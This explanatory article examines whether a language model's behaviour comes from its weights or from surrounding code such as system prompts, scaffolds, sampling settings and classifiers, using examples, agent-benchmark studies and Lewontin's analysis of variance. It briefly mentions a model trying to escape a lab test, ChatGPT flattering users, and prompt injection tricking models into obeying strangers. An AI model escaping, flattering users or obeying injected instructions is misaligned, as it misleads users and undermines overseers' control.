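# Do a Model's Weights or the Code Around It Determine Its Behaviour?

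## What are a model's weights, and what is the code around them?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every small piece of text that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, as do the "agents" that write software or search the web for a user. A model's weights, also called its parameters, are a very long list of numbers that are set during training and normally stay unchanged while the model is in use. The code around the weights is ordinary software that collects the text, runs it through the network and uses the result. Users only encounter the two together, as a deployed system, and people disagree about which part matters more for how that system behaves.

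A toy model shows the division between weights and code. *microgpt*, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, is a single file of 200 lines of Python that trains and runs a tiny language model. *DS 6042 · Lab 02* (2026), a university class page that builds on it, includes a copy trained on 32,033 first names. The visitor types a letter and the model completes it into something that looks like a name. The model has 4,192 weights, which the page offers as a separate download. The Python code contains no rules about what names look like. Whatever the model has learned about names is in the weights, and the same program would produce gibberish if they were replaced with random numbers.

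### How training sets the weights

A model's weights start as random numbers. During training, a program runs some text through the network, measures the error in its prediction, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced that error, then repeats this with more text. Engineers choose the data, the network's architecture and the rule for measuring error, but not the value of any particular weight.

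Most of the training text is used in pretraining, where the network learns to predict the next token (a word, part of a word or a single character). The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the actual next token, so it is high for a confident wrong guess and almost zero for a confident right one. The Chinese company DeepSeek, which releases its weights for anyone to download, used 33 trillion tokens for the larger of the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Pretraining produces a base model, which does little except continue text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model continued with George W. Bush, followed by text about the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the calendar for 2009.

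Fine-tuning applies the same measure to sample conversations with good replies. The training program ignores the user's messages when it measures error, so the weights shift only toward producing the replies. Lambert estimates that around a million prompts are enough for a good foundation, which is far less text than pretraining uses.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, a grader scores each whole answer, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. The grader can be an automatic check for maths or code. For manner and helpfulness, it is often a reward model, a second network that developers train on people's choices between pairs of answers. Tülu 3 405B, which went through these later stages, answered the 2006 prompt in two sentences and stopped.

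Developers train models in different ways. DeepSeek's engineers used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to train more than ten separate specialist models, in fields such as mathematics and coding. They then trained one network to match the specialists' probabilities, so the final model is still a single set of weights.

After training, the weights normally stay fixed. Nothing a user types changes them, so the next user's request runs through the same weights. Because a model's knowledge therefore ends with its training data, the model on its own has trouble with a question like Lambert's example, "Who is the president today?"

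### One request, step by step

Suppose someone opens a chat application and types "What is the weather in Lisbon today?"

The application first puts its own text in front of the question. This system prompt contains standing instructions from the developer or operator, and the user usually does not see it. It often supplies the date and time, or patches some unwanted behaviour. It can also work as a setting. When a user of DeepSeek-V4 picks the mode called "Think Max", the software inserts a paragraph at the top of the system prompt that opens with "Reasoning Effort: Absolute maximum with no shortcuts permitted." (The paragraph does not do all the work. DeepSeek also used different length penalties for each mode during reinforcement learning.)

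A short piece of code, the chat template, joins the system prompt and the user's message into one string. It labels each message with a role (system, user or assistant) and puts special markers at the start and end of each. It then adds a marker that opens the assistant's turn, so that the most probable continuation is a reply. The network has no separate channel for instructions. It treats the system prompt differently from the user's message only because it was trained on conversations in the same format.

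Next, a tokenizer cuts the string into tokens and replaces each one with its number in a fixed vocabulary. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* (2026) lists a vocabulary of 129,280 tokens for the August release of the larger DeepSeek model.

The inference code then runs the token numbers through the network. This code is a generic program that can run any other weights of the same shape. The network is a long series of multiplications and additions in which the weights are the multipliers, and its output is a probability for each of the 129,280 tokens. The program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again. It stops when it draws the token that marks the end of the turn.

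In symbols, each step is:

y ~ p_θ(y | context)

Here y is the next token, and the sign ~ means "drawn at random from". The letter p stands for the probabilities over the whole vocabulary, and θ (theta) for the weights, all of them at once. The vertical bar reads "given". The context is all the text that the model receives when it produces this token: the system prompt, the conversation, anything that tools have returned, and the model's own output so far. A reply of many tokens is a chain of such draws, and its probability is the product of the steps:

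p_θ(y₁, y₂, … | context) = p_θ(y₁ | context) × p_θ(y₂ | context, y₁) × …

So the short formula also works for a whole reply, where y is the reply and the context is everything before it. Because the draw is random, the same question can get two different answers even when θ and the context are unchanged.

The inference code controls that draw. Most programs have a setting called temperature, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities beforehand. If only two tokens are possible, with probabilities of 80 and 20 per cent, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to 94 and 6, and a temperature of 2 changes them to 67 and 33. The program can also rule out tokens altogether, as in constrained decoding, where it blocks every token that would break a required format, such as a form with fixed fields. Users therefore often get tokens drawn from an adjusted version of p_θ.

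### What the outer layers add

Up to this point the system can only chat. A scaffold is the software that turns a model into an agent by supplying prompts, tools, memory and a loop. (Many authors say "harness" for the same thing.)

Lambert fits a working loop into eight lines of Python. The loop sends the messages to the model and checks the reply for a tool call. If there is none, it returns the reply to the user and stops. Otherwise it runs the call, appends the result to the messages and starts again. Each pass through the weights works as before, but the context grows between passes. One user request may trigger a great many passes.

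A tool is a function that the scaffold will run on request, such as a web search or a command on the user's computer. A model outputs only tokens, so it cannot open a network connection or move a file itself. The scaffold puts a description of each tool into the context, the model writes a request in an agreed format, and the scaffold executes it. Tools therefore bring new text into the context and turn the model's output into actions. But the ability to write a usable request at the right moment has to be trained into the weights.

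Before the model starts its reply, the application can also determine whether to search the web. With DeepSeek-V4, it can append a special token to the user's question, and the same weights that generate the reply then classify whether the question needs a search. Older designs used a separate small model for this.

The code around the model also controls what stays in its context. The context has a maximum length, which is one million tokens for DeepSeek-V4, and search results can fill it quickly, so scaffolds shorten or summarise them. With the earlier DeepSeek-V3.2, software deleted the model's reasoning (the working it writes out before an answer) whenever a new user message arrived, and the model had to rebuild its understanding of the problem from scratch. With V4, the software keeps the reasoning throughout a conversation that uses tools, but still deletes it at each new message in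 ordinary chats. Some agent frameworks pass tool results to the model as if they were user messages. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the reasoning may not be kept in these frameworks, in which case the same weights work from a shorter context.

The scaffold provides memory by saving notes to a file or database and pasting them into the context of a later session. The weights do not change between those sessions, so when a chatbot greets a returning user by name, it is usually because software put the name in the context.

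The last layer is the safeguard classifier, a separate model or filter that inspects text on its way in or out and can block it. Lambert names WildGuard and Llama Guard as examples. A blocked question never reaches the main model, but when the classifier blocks a reply, the main model has already written it and the user gets a refusal instead. Many of these classifiers are themselves neural networks, so "the code around the weights" often includes the weights of other models.

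### Three answers about the weather

We can use three set-ups to put the earlier Lisbon question to the same set of weights, which has been through all the training stages. The replies here are invented but typical.

| Set-up | What the context contains | Likely reply |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | A general system prompt and the question | "I can't look up live weather", perhaps with a word on Lisbon's climate |
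| Search tool | The same text, a description of the tool, and then the search results | "18 degrees, with light rain this afternoon" |
| Weather ban | The same text as with no tool, plus the line "Do not discuss the weather" | "Sorry, I can't help with weather questions" |

θ is identical in all three rows. With no tool, today's weather is missing from the context and cannot be in the weights either, because training ended before today. What the weights do account for is the manner of failing: a model with different training might have made up a forecast.

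Adding the search tool changes the answer. The forecast comes from the search engine, and the scaffold passes it to the model. The weights produce the search request and the sentence that summarises the results. A base model in the same scaffold would probably never have produced a request that the loop could recognise.

With the ban in place, the model refuses because of one added line of context. But the line works only because fine-tuning and reinforcement learning produced weights that give high probability to replies that follow a system prompt. A base model might well continue the same line as if it came from a web page.

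The system prompt only makes the model less likely to discuss the weather, so a persistent user may still get a forecast out of it. An operator who wanted a stricter ban could also put a classifier on the output, which would block any forecast it detected.

### Size and readability

A model's weights are much larger than the code around them. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model has 1.6 trillion weights. It uses only 49 billion of them to produce each token, because the network consists largely of "experts" that run a few at a time. DeepSeek stores the expert weights at half a byte each, and at that rate 1.6 trillion weights take up about 800 gigabytes.

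A program that runs a model can be very short by comparison. Karpathy's *llama2.c* runs Meta's Llama 2 models with a 700-line C program, according to its SourceForge page. (Notes in a catalogue of code repositories count about 973 lines, so the SourceForge figure is probably out of date.) Scaffolds can be shorter still. The agent at the centre of *mini-swe-agent*, an open-source scaffold for programming tasks, takes about 100 lines of Python, plus a bit more code to connect it to a model and a computer. SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, uses it as the common scaffold for comparing models. Karpathy's nanochat, a complete ChatGPT-style system with training, inference and a web page to chat on, has around 8,000 lines (Willison, 2025, *nanochat*).

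These programs are minimal, and commercial ones are far longer. In practice, llama2.c can run only models of up to about 7 billion weights. Much of the extra code in a commercial inference program improves speed and memory use, and Karpathy says everything beyond his 200 lines "is just efficiency". But the extra code in a commercial product's scaffold may contain prompts, tools and permission rules that change what users get.

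The code is also easier to understand than the weights, because a programmer can read it and follow what it does. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the company behind Claude, points out that when a character in a video game speaks a line, someone programmed it in. A language model, he writes, contains "vast matrices of billions of numbers" whose workings nobody designed directly. In the weather example, anyone reading the scaffold can find the line that runs a search, but no line explains why the model asked for one.

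Researchers have begun to interpret the weights. Anthropic's team found more than 30 million "features" in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. Features are patterns of activity inside the network that correspond to concepts a person can recognise. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more.

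## What exactly is claimed, and by whom?

People who say that a model's behaviour comes from its weights and not from code can mean several things. 3Blue1Brown's *Neural Networks*, a popular set of online maths lessons, says that the weights entirely determine how a language model behaves. It also says that the same prompt usually gets a different answer each time. Both statements are true only if "behaves" refers to the probabilities that the network computes, not to the answer on the screen.

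Other people use nearly the same sentence to say who wrote a behaviour, which part of a product matters most, or how to fix a fault. Counting the original, that makes four separate claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

### Four claims

The origin claim, made about one behaviour at a time, is that the behaviour arose in training and no programmer wrote it as code. To refute it, someone would have to find text that a person wrote to produce the behaviour, such as a rule in the program or a line in the system prompt. Suppose a chatbot answers every question about voting with the same link to an official website. A developer may well have written a rule for that. If the chatbot also flatters its users, and nobody can find an instruction to do so, the flattery probably came from training.

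The function claim is that the weights fix how the model responds to every possible context. In the notation p_θ(y | context), a given θ yields one set of probabilities for each context. To refute this, someone would have to run the same weights on the same context and get different probabilities, not just a different random draw from the same ones. Rounding differences between machines shift the probabilities very slightly, but few people would count that as a refutation. The claim is true almost by definition for a given architecture, but it does take the architecture for granted, since the weights are only a list of numbers and the inference code has to multiply them in the right order.

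The dominance claim is that differences in deployed behaviour come mostly from differences in weights. A fair test would run several models in each of several set-ups, and the claim would fail if behaviour varied more between set-ups than between models. But the result depends on which models and set-ups the tester includes. The weights will look very important if the tester compares a tiny model with a very large one, and irrelevant if the tester compares two versions of a chatbot that share the same weights.

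The repair claim is that developers can remove unwanted learned behaviour only by changing the weights. A counterexample would be a fault that did not return after developers got rid of it with a new prompt, a filter or a change to the tools. Whether the claim is true depends largely on what "remove" means. If it means removing the behaviour from the model, the repair claim follows from the function claim, because the same weights will always respond to the same context in the same way. If it means that users no longer encounter the behaviour, the claim could easily be false. For example, a model may learn to swear in training, and a short filter may stop nearly every swear word from reaching users. The origin claim would then be true, but the repair claim would be false in the sense that matters to users.

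### From "Software 2.0" to "grown, not crafted"

In *Software 2.0* (2017), Karpathy, who then ran AI at Tesla, divided programs into two kinds. Programmers write Software 1.0 line by line, in languages such as Python. Software 2.0 consists of the weights of a neural network, which no human writes. People choose a goal, such as winning at Go or matching a set of labelled examples, and outline the network's architecture. A training program then searches for weights that meet the goal. Karpathy compared training to compiling, which turns a programmer's source code into a file the computer can run. He likened the dataset and the architecture to the source code, and the weights to the finished program.

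This is the origin claim, but Karpathy did not set weights against code. For him the weights were code, written by an optimiser.

He also came close to the repair claim. When a network fails in rare cases, he wrote, engineers add more labelled examples of those cases and do not write code. That described what engineers did in 2017, and he didn't argue that nothing else could work. Many of his examples were networks that recognise images or speech. These take in pixels or sound, with no place for a written instruction, so anyone who wanted different behaviour had little to change besides the weights. (AlphaGo Zero, his Go example, did have more around it. It ran a hand-written search through possible moves, which his one-line description left out.)

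Karpathy, who made the best-known early statement about weights, now counts prompts as programs too. In a later talk, which Trencseni (2025) summarised in *Karpathy*, he added Software 3.0, in which people program a language model in English and the prompt is the source code.

The comparison with growing things became common later. According to Amodei, Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic and a pioneer of research into the insides of neural networks, likes to say that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built". Amodei compares training to raising a plant. A gardener chooses the species, the water, the sunlight and perhaps a trellis, but not the position of each leaf. AI developers likewise set only the conditions, and the mechanisms inside the model form during training. *The Opacity of Descent*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, similarly argues that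 researchers have intuitions about architectures and loss functions before training, but can tell only afterwards what kind of solution it found.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares titled a chapter "Grown, Not Crafted" in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which argues that superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone. On the chapter's online page, they write that AIs are "code running on computers" but unlike traditional handcrafted software. In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), Soares said that when a model tries to escape in a laboratory test, people can't look through the code, find a line like "escape lab equals true" and set it to false. Humans write the process that uses data to shape the model, he said, but they don't understand what comes out.

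The book's website supports this with a description of one of Meta's Llama models. *A Full Description of an LLM* begins with the model's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. Each token has its own list of 16,384 numbers, so these lists alone contain about 2.1 billion weights. No human chose any of these numbers or knows what the list for a particular word means. The site contrasts this with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. According to another page, *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, Deep Blue's engineers could have explained every number in it and predicted with some confidence what changing one would do.

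Yudkowsky and Soares go on to argue in *Why does gradient descent matter?* that engineers who do not understand what they have grown have far less ability to shape its behaviour. This claim about control goes beyond the claim about origin and needs its own support, since a doctor can treat some illnesses without knowing how the drug works.

### What the phrase leaves out

By November 2025 the gardening comparison had reached the trade press, where Bhattacharya (2025) used it in *We don't craft AI, we grow it* to argue for humility and slower deployment. But the comparison is much older than language models, and people have applied it to ordinary software. *After forty years still no silver bullet* (2026) quotes the essay "No Silver Bullet", in which the computer scientist Fred Brooks wrote that the secret of the brain is that "it is grown, not built", and added, "So it must be with our software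 systems." Brooks wanted programmers to start with a small working program and add to it gradually. Someone still writes every line of such a program, so "grown" doesn't by itself mean that nobody wrote the behaviour.

In *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, the cognitive scientist Sean Trott credits the phrase with conveying that humans create these models but lack the control and understanding they usually have over a machine. The verb also allows for a human role, since plants grow and people grow plants. Dark matter would be a worse comparison because, although it is also poorly understood, nobody made it.

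Trott's reservation is that the phrase leaves unclear what is unknown and why. Researchers know the training objective and how training adjusts the weights. With an open-weight model, they also know the value of every weight and each mathematical operation that turns an input into a prediction. But Trott finds that they can't reliably predict which abilities a model will pick up without explicit training, and that they mostly don't know how the weights produce a given behaviour, even when they can see every weight.

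He illustrates both with an imaginary machine of cogs and levers. Its builders train it to give off particular patterns of exhaust fumes for different inputs. It does this well, but to their surprise it has also learned to drive back and forth sensibly. They can see every cog but still have to investigate which ones make it move.

Trott would rather state the gaps in a plain sentence, which works better for the present question. Both gaps concern the model. We can't infer from either gap how much of a chatbot's behaviour depends on its prompt, because a researcher who knows nothing about how the weights work could still measure the effect of editing the prompt.

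### The argument, step by step

None of these writers sets out a numbered argument, but their remarks fit together into one:

1. The same generic inference code runs well-behaved and badly behaved models.
2. Exchanging the weights changes the behaviour.
3. No line of code states the behaviour.
4. So the weights determine the behaviour.

Premise 1 is true of inference code. A program like *llama2.c* will run any Llama 2 weights, including a copy fine-tuned to be abusive. But the premise is not true of system prompts, scaffolds and filters, which companies write for particular products and sometimes for particular models. If one company's chatbot is polite and another's is rude, they probably differ in both their weights and their prompts. Because most of the code that could affect their behaviour also differs, an observer can't attribute the whole difference to the weights.

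Premise 2 is also true. The name-writing model produces gibberish if its weights are replaced with random numbers. This proves that the weights affect behaviour, but not that they alone do. In the Lisbon example, adding one line to the prompt turned an attempt to answer into a refusal, with θ unchanged. If the first test proved that the weights determine behaviour, then by the same reasoning this one would prove that the prompt does.

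Most of the argument's persuasive force comes from premise 3, which also needs the most care. Soares points out that inference code contains no line about flattery or escape. But a system prompt can state a behaviour outright ("Do not discuss the weather"), and so can a filter's rules. Anyone who wants to apply the premise to a product has to read those first, too.

People also disagree about what counts as code. David Manheim's *AI is not Software* (2024) holds that a running model "isn't executing code that produces the output" but using a probability model that grew in training. One commenter replied that it is literally executing code. Another observed that a programmer could paste the weights into the program as constants, and then everything would be code. I don't think this disagreement matters much for premise 3.

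 Wherever the numbers sit, no person chose them, and the origin claim needs nothing more.

The larger weakness is that code can affect a behaviour without specifying it. A high temperature setting can produce more factual errors, though the line that sets it contains nothing about them. A model could not delete files without a scaffold that lets it run commands, though the scaffold contains nothing about deleting files. The same is true of ordinary programs. Deep Blue found most of its moves by searching, so no line of its code listed them. A commenter on Manheim's essay pointed out that many ordinary bugs come from an unforeseen combination of inputs, code and data. Deep Blue differs from a language model in that its engineers chose its parts and could explain them.

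In the conclusion, "determine" can mean either fixing the output for every possible input or making the larger difference to a particular output. In the function f(x) = 2x + 1, the 2 and the 1 act as weights. They fix the output for every x, but nobody can work out the output without knowing x. If x is 10, the output is 21. Changing the first weight from 2 to 3 raises the output to 31, a difference of 10. Keeping the original weights and changing x from 10 to 20 raises the output from 21 to 41, a difference of 20, so the input mattered twice as much as the weight. If x had only moved from 10 to 11, the output would have changed by 2, and the weight would have mattered five times as much as the input.

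The weights "determine" the function in each of these cases, but whether they account for most of the difference between two outputs depends on how much the weights and the inputs vary. The same is true of p_θ(y | context), where the context is the input. The weights can therefore determine the function without accounting for most of the difference between two outputs.

### What defenders can reply

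Defenders of the argument can answer that the weights also determine how a model responds to any prompt. The weather ban, for instance, works only if training has taught the model to follow system prompts. Boyd Kane's *Why your boss isn't worried about AI* (2025) makes this reply about prompt injections, text that tricks a model into following a stranger's instructions. Kane writes that prompt injections can cause bad behaviour, but that they "only work because of the data" used in training.

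This is correct, and it means a prompt can't act on its own. But the weights also need some context to produce a reply. If training has given a model both a formal manner and a crude one, the prompt may determine which one users see. A defender might add that a prompt can only draw on what training put there. No instruction will get a sonnet out of the model that writes first names. That limits what prompts can achieve, but it doesn't show how much of the difference between two capable chatbots comes from their prompts.

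The reply also applies only to the parts of the system that work by adding text to the context. When a classifier blocks an answer or the inference code rules out a token, the effect does not depend on how the model reads anything. One of Manheim's commenters gave the example of a Discord bot whose software lets the model only post messages, and only when someone types a keyword. Manheim answered that this does not mean the AI is controlled, "just that it's being constrained by the system".

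Both could be right. The model inside the bot has the same tendencies as before, and the people in the chat are still safe from most of what it might do. The two disagree about which of these facts to call "behaviour". Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor side with the commenter on safety, arguing that it is not a property of the model alone.

### Which claims still need evidence

The origin claim follows from the argument for any behaviour that remains when plain inference code runs the weights without special instructions. If a behaviour appears only in a finished product, someone first has to rule out the prompt and the filters as causes. The function claim also follows, but it hardly needs the argument because it restates what a neural network is. It also explains less than it seems to. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this kind of knowledge to explaining a car's gears with quantum physics,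 which is accurate but doesn't help anyone understand how the gears work.

It does not follow that either the weights or the code around them dominates a model's behaviour. Showing that requires experiments that vary the two separately, as researchers have done with agents and their scaffolds.

Supporters of the repair claim offer mixed evidence for it. Soares told Clearer Thinking that when ChatGPT was flattering users too much, OpenAI added a system prompt against it, which "largely didn't work". This supports the claim only weakly, because a different prompt or a filter might have worked better.

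A case Yudkowsky describes on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* site suggests the opposite. Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, gave 9.11 as the answer when asked whether 9.9 or 9.11 was bigger. Researchers at the lab Transluce looked at the activations, the temporary numbers the network computes while handling a question. Some of the strongest were linked to the September 11 attacks, dates and Bible verses, and 9.11 does come after 9.9 in a list of dates or verses. When the researchers suppressed the activations for dates and Bible verses, the model gave the right answer.

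They had fixed a learned error without retraining. Strictly, this refutes the repair claim for that one question, although a defender could object that holding an activation at zero has the same effect as zeroing the weights that multiply it. Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration and noted that the fix would have been trivial if the fault had been in a five-line Python program.

Changing the weights may not remove a fault either. *Why your boss isn't worried about AI* warns that developers who retrain a model can check only that the behaviour is gone for the prompts they tested. A user may later find a prompt that brings it back. The same is true of a new system prompt or a filter. A fair test of the repair claim would therefore try retraining and outside fixes on the same fault, then use the same new prompts to try to bring the fault back in each case.

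## How can one tell whether the weights or the code produced a behaviour?

The basic test is to change either the weights or the code, keep the other fixed, and see whether the behaviour changes. Suppose a chatbot flatters its users. A developer can run the same weights without the system prompt. If the flattery continues, the prompt was not necessary for it. The developer can also keep the prompt and load another model's weights. If the flattery then stops, it depended on something in the original weights.

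Swapping the weights or the scaffold shows which one produced a behaviour only if nothing else changes. In *MedicalHarness*, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) ran five models in each of five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks. They kept the tasks, weights, serving software, context window, time limit and random seeds the same when they swapped scaffolds. However, each swap still changed the prompts, tool formats and retry rules together. They also had to decide which scaffold settings to leave unchanged. The ZeroClaw scaffold dropped its list of tools after about 11 rounds of tool use, so they raised that limit to 200 to let it complete the tasks.

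### Why one exchange can mislead

A behaviour may need both a certain model and a certain prompt. In the Lisbon example, the weather ban works only on a model that has been through the later stages of training. A tester who adds the ban to a base model's context sees no refusal and might conclude that prompts have no effect. Another tester, who replaces the base weights with the trained ones but leaves out the ban, also sees no refusal and might conclude that the weights have no effect.

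This also happens with real agents. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested three models in two scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs. In the scaffold R2E-Gym, Devstral-2 solved 34.9 per cent of the tasks and DeepSWE-preview 34.4 per cent, so the choice of weights seemed not to matter. In nano-agent, a simpler scaffold, the same two models solved 63.5 and 31.4 per cent. (R2E-Gym allowed 100 tool calls per task and nano-agent 500, which may be part of the reason.)

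One setting in the inference code can also reverse the result. DeepSWE-preview is a version of Qwen3-32B that its developers fine-tuned for programming, using the R2E-Gym scaffold. In that scaffold, with each model at its recommended temperature, DeepSWE-preview scored 34.4 per cent and Qwen3-32B scored 23.9 per cent. At temperature 0, DeepSWE-preview scored 19.2 per cent and Qwen3-32B scored 22.3 per cent.

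For these reasons, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, call for testing at least two models in each of at least two scaffolds, while keeping the tasks, execution environment and stopping rules the same. They also accept tests that put every model in one fixed scaffold, but the resulting ranking applies only to that scaffold.

### How researchers split the variation

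Once every model has run in every scaffold, researchers can write each score as a sum. Wang and colleagues use this one:

y = μ + α_m + β_h + γ_mh + ε

Here y is model m's average score over all the tasks in one run with scaffold h, and μ is the mean of all the scores in the grid. The model effect, α_m, is the difference between model m's mean score and μ. The scaffold effect, β_h, is the same difference for scaffold h. The interaction, γ_mh, is what remains of a pair's mean score after subtracting μ and both effects. It is positive when the pair scores higher than the two effects alone would predict. The last term, ε, is the difference between a single run's score and the mean for its pair.

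Some of these numbers are negative, so we square them and add up the squares over every run in the grid. This gives four sums of squares: SS_M for the models, SS_H for the scaffolds (the H stands for "harness"), SS_MH for the interaction and SS_E for the differences between repeated runs. If every pair has the same number of runs, the four sums add up to SS_T, the total squared distance of the scores from μ. Dividing any of the four by SS_T gives its variance share.

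Wang and colleagues then combine two of the shares:

harness share = (SS_H + SS_MH) / SS_T

This is the fraction of the variation that comes from moving the same model between scaffolds, and it was about a quarter in their own grid. It includes the interaction between model and scaffold, which belongs to neither side alone. A "model share" built in the same way, (SS_M + SS_MH) / SS_T, would include the interaction too, so the two shares could add up to more than 100 per cent.

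### A worked example

Suppose model A scores 40 per cent in scaffold S and 60 per cent in scaffold T, while model B scores 50 per cent in both. Suppose also, for simplicity, that repeated runs always give the same score, so SS_E is zero.

| | Scaffold S | Scaffold T | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 60 | 50 |
| Model B | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Mean | 45 | 55 | 50 |

Both models average 50, so both model effects are zero. The scaffold effects are −5 for S and +5 for T, and their squares sum to 4 × 25 = 100 over the four cells. From the means alone, A should score 45 in S, but it scores 40, so the interaction there is −5. The interaction is 5 or −5 in each of the other cells, so its squares sum to another 100. The total is 200, so the model accounts for 0 per cent of the variation, the scaffold for 50 per cent and the interaction for 50 per cent.

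If model C, which scores 10 per cent in both scaffolds, replaces B, the overall mean falls to 30 per cent and the model effects become +20 for A and −20 for C.

| | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Model (SS_M) | 0 (0%) | 1,600 (89%) |
| Scaffold (SS_H) | 100 (50%) | 100 (5.6%) |
| Interaction (SS_MH) | 100 (50%) | 100 (5.6%) |
| Total (SS_T) | 200 | 1,800 |
| Harness share | 100% | 11% |

Neither A nor the scaffolds changed. The sums for the scaffold and the interaction are still 100 each, and their shares fell only because C is so much weaker than A. A variance share therefore describes the sample of models and scaffolds compared, not the weights of any model in it.

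A and B behave differently despite the share of 0 per cent in the first grid, since A gains 20 points from a change of scaffold and B gains nothing. The size of the interaction also does not show whether the ranking depends on the scaffold. It is 100 in both grids, but A and B swap places between S and T, while A beats C with both scaffolds.

Published figures depend on the sample in the same way. Zhang and colleagues found that scaffolds produced 7.8 times as much variance as models, but they tested only three models, chosen because they were close together on a leaderboard. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) attributed 41.4 per cent of explained variance to the models' reasoning ability and 1.5 per cent to the scaffold, using models as far apart as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two results don't contradict each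 other, because the samples differed. The choice of benchmark matters too. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), the interaction between scaffold and benchmark was about three times as large as the scaffold's own effect.

Whether a model and a scaffold interact can depend on the unit of measurement. Suppose a scaffold raises one model's success rate from 10 to 20 per cent and another's from 40 to 60. The second model gains twice as much in percentage points, which is an interaction. But the odds of success rise by the same factor, 2.25, for both models: from 1:9 to 1:4 for the first and from 2:3 to 3:2 for the second. There is therefore no interaction in log-odds, the scale that Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) use for their calculations in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*.

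### Lewontin on genes and environment

The classic statement of this problem is the geneticist Lewontin's *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974). It discusses heritability, the share of the variation in a trait that goes with differences in genes. Many people took a high heritability to mean that changing the environment would do little good.

Richard Lewontin compared two ways of building a wall. When both workers lay bricks, a count of each man's bricks shows how much he contributed. When one of them only prepares mortar for the other, Lewontin thought it made no sense to divide the credit by comparing the amounts of mortar and brick. A single chatbot reply is like the second wall because it needs both weights and context. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, notes that biologists widely accept this point about individuals, but that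 one factor may still be responsible for more of the variation in a population.

Lewontin called the analysis of variance a "local analysis", because its result depends on which genes and environments are present. If everyone in a population has the same version of a gene, that gene contributes nothing to the variation, however strongly it affects the trait. He wanted biologists to study instead the "norm of reaction", a table that gives the trait for every combination of genotype and environment. In one of his diagrams, two genotypes do equally well on average, but one does better in the cold and the other in the heat. If most of the population lives in the cold, the analysis of variance finds a strong effect of genotype and very little interaction.

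He also warned against treating a factor's share of the variation as the amount that would disappear if that factor were held constant, a mistake he found in the psychologist Arthur Jensen's work on IQ. In the grid with A and B, the four scores have a variance of 50, and the model accounts for none of it. On that reading, using only model A should leave the variance at 50, but A's two scores, 40 and 60, have a variance of 100.

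This argument applies to models almost unchanged, with weights in place of genes and scaffolds or prompts in place of environments. Lewontin pointed out that a trait can have a heritability of 1.0 and still change completely after a simple change in the environment. Doctors manage some inborn errors of metabolism, for example, with a special diet. Likewise, a fault might follow a model through every scaffold in a test and then disappear with a prompt nobody had tried. A large share for the model is therefore evidence for the dominance claim among the systems tested, but not for the repair claim that only retraining can fix the fault.

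Lewontin made an exception for cases where every change of environment has the same effect on every genotype. There is then no interaction, and the differences measured in one population also hold in others. The equivalent for models would be a scaffold that adds 20 points to any model's score. The differences in points would then carry over, but the shares would still depend on how far apart the chosen models' scores were.

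Researchers can run experiments on models that they can't run on people. Lewontin thought it impossible to measure norms of reaction for complex human traits, because nobody can test the same genotype in a variety of environments. But anyone who has a model's weights can copy them exactly and run them in as many scaffolds as their budget allows, from the same starting point each time.

Researchers can also choose which models to pair with which scaffolds. Companies often pair their own models with their own scaffolds, so a comparison of finished products can confuse the effects of the two. Testing every model with every scaffold avoids this. Lewontin described a similar problem in genetics, where genes affect skin colour, which leads to discrimination in hiring and then to low income, and the whole chain would simply show up as heritability of economic success.

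Models are the harder case in another respect, because a human population lives in some actual set of environments, whereas there is no natural population of scaffolds to sample from. Zhang and colleagues also list the lack of an agreed way to measure how different two scaffolds are as an open problem. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, criticises Lewontin's examples for not clearly separating effects from the measurable factors behind them. Similarly, we can know that scaffold T adds 20 points to A's score without knowing whether its prompts, its tools or its retry rule did so.

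### Noise between identical runs

The worked example left out repeated runs, but real scores vary even when the weights and the code stay the same. Bjarnason and colleagues tested their three models with two scaffolds at two temperatures, running each of the 12 configurations ten times on all 500 tasks. The gap between the best and worst of ten identical runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The median standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a run from the average, was 1.5 points.

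Temperature 0 did not remove the noise. At that setting the program always takes the most probable token, but rounding differences and the way servers group requests sometimes make a different token the most probable. This might change a word or two in a chat, but it can change every later step an agent takes. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B produced the same 93 tokens, then wrote "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, it looked inside a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while in the second it searched a whole directory and solved the task.

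Noise of this size can easily be mistaken for an effect of the scaffold. *CausalOdyssey* (2026) describes a system that ranks possible diagnoses of rare diseases, and reports tests in which its later components were removed one at a time. These components run after the ranking is complete and cannot affect it, but the scores still moved by 1 to 2.5 points because each test ran the ranking model again. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), an apparent gain of 0.300 on one task fell to zero when the tester repeated the runs.

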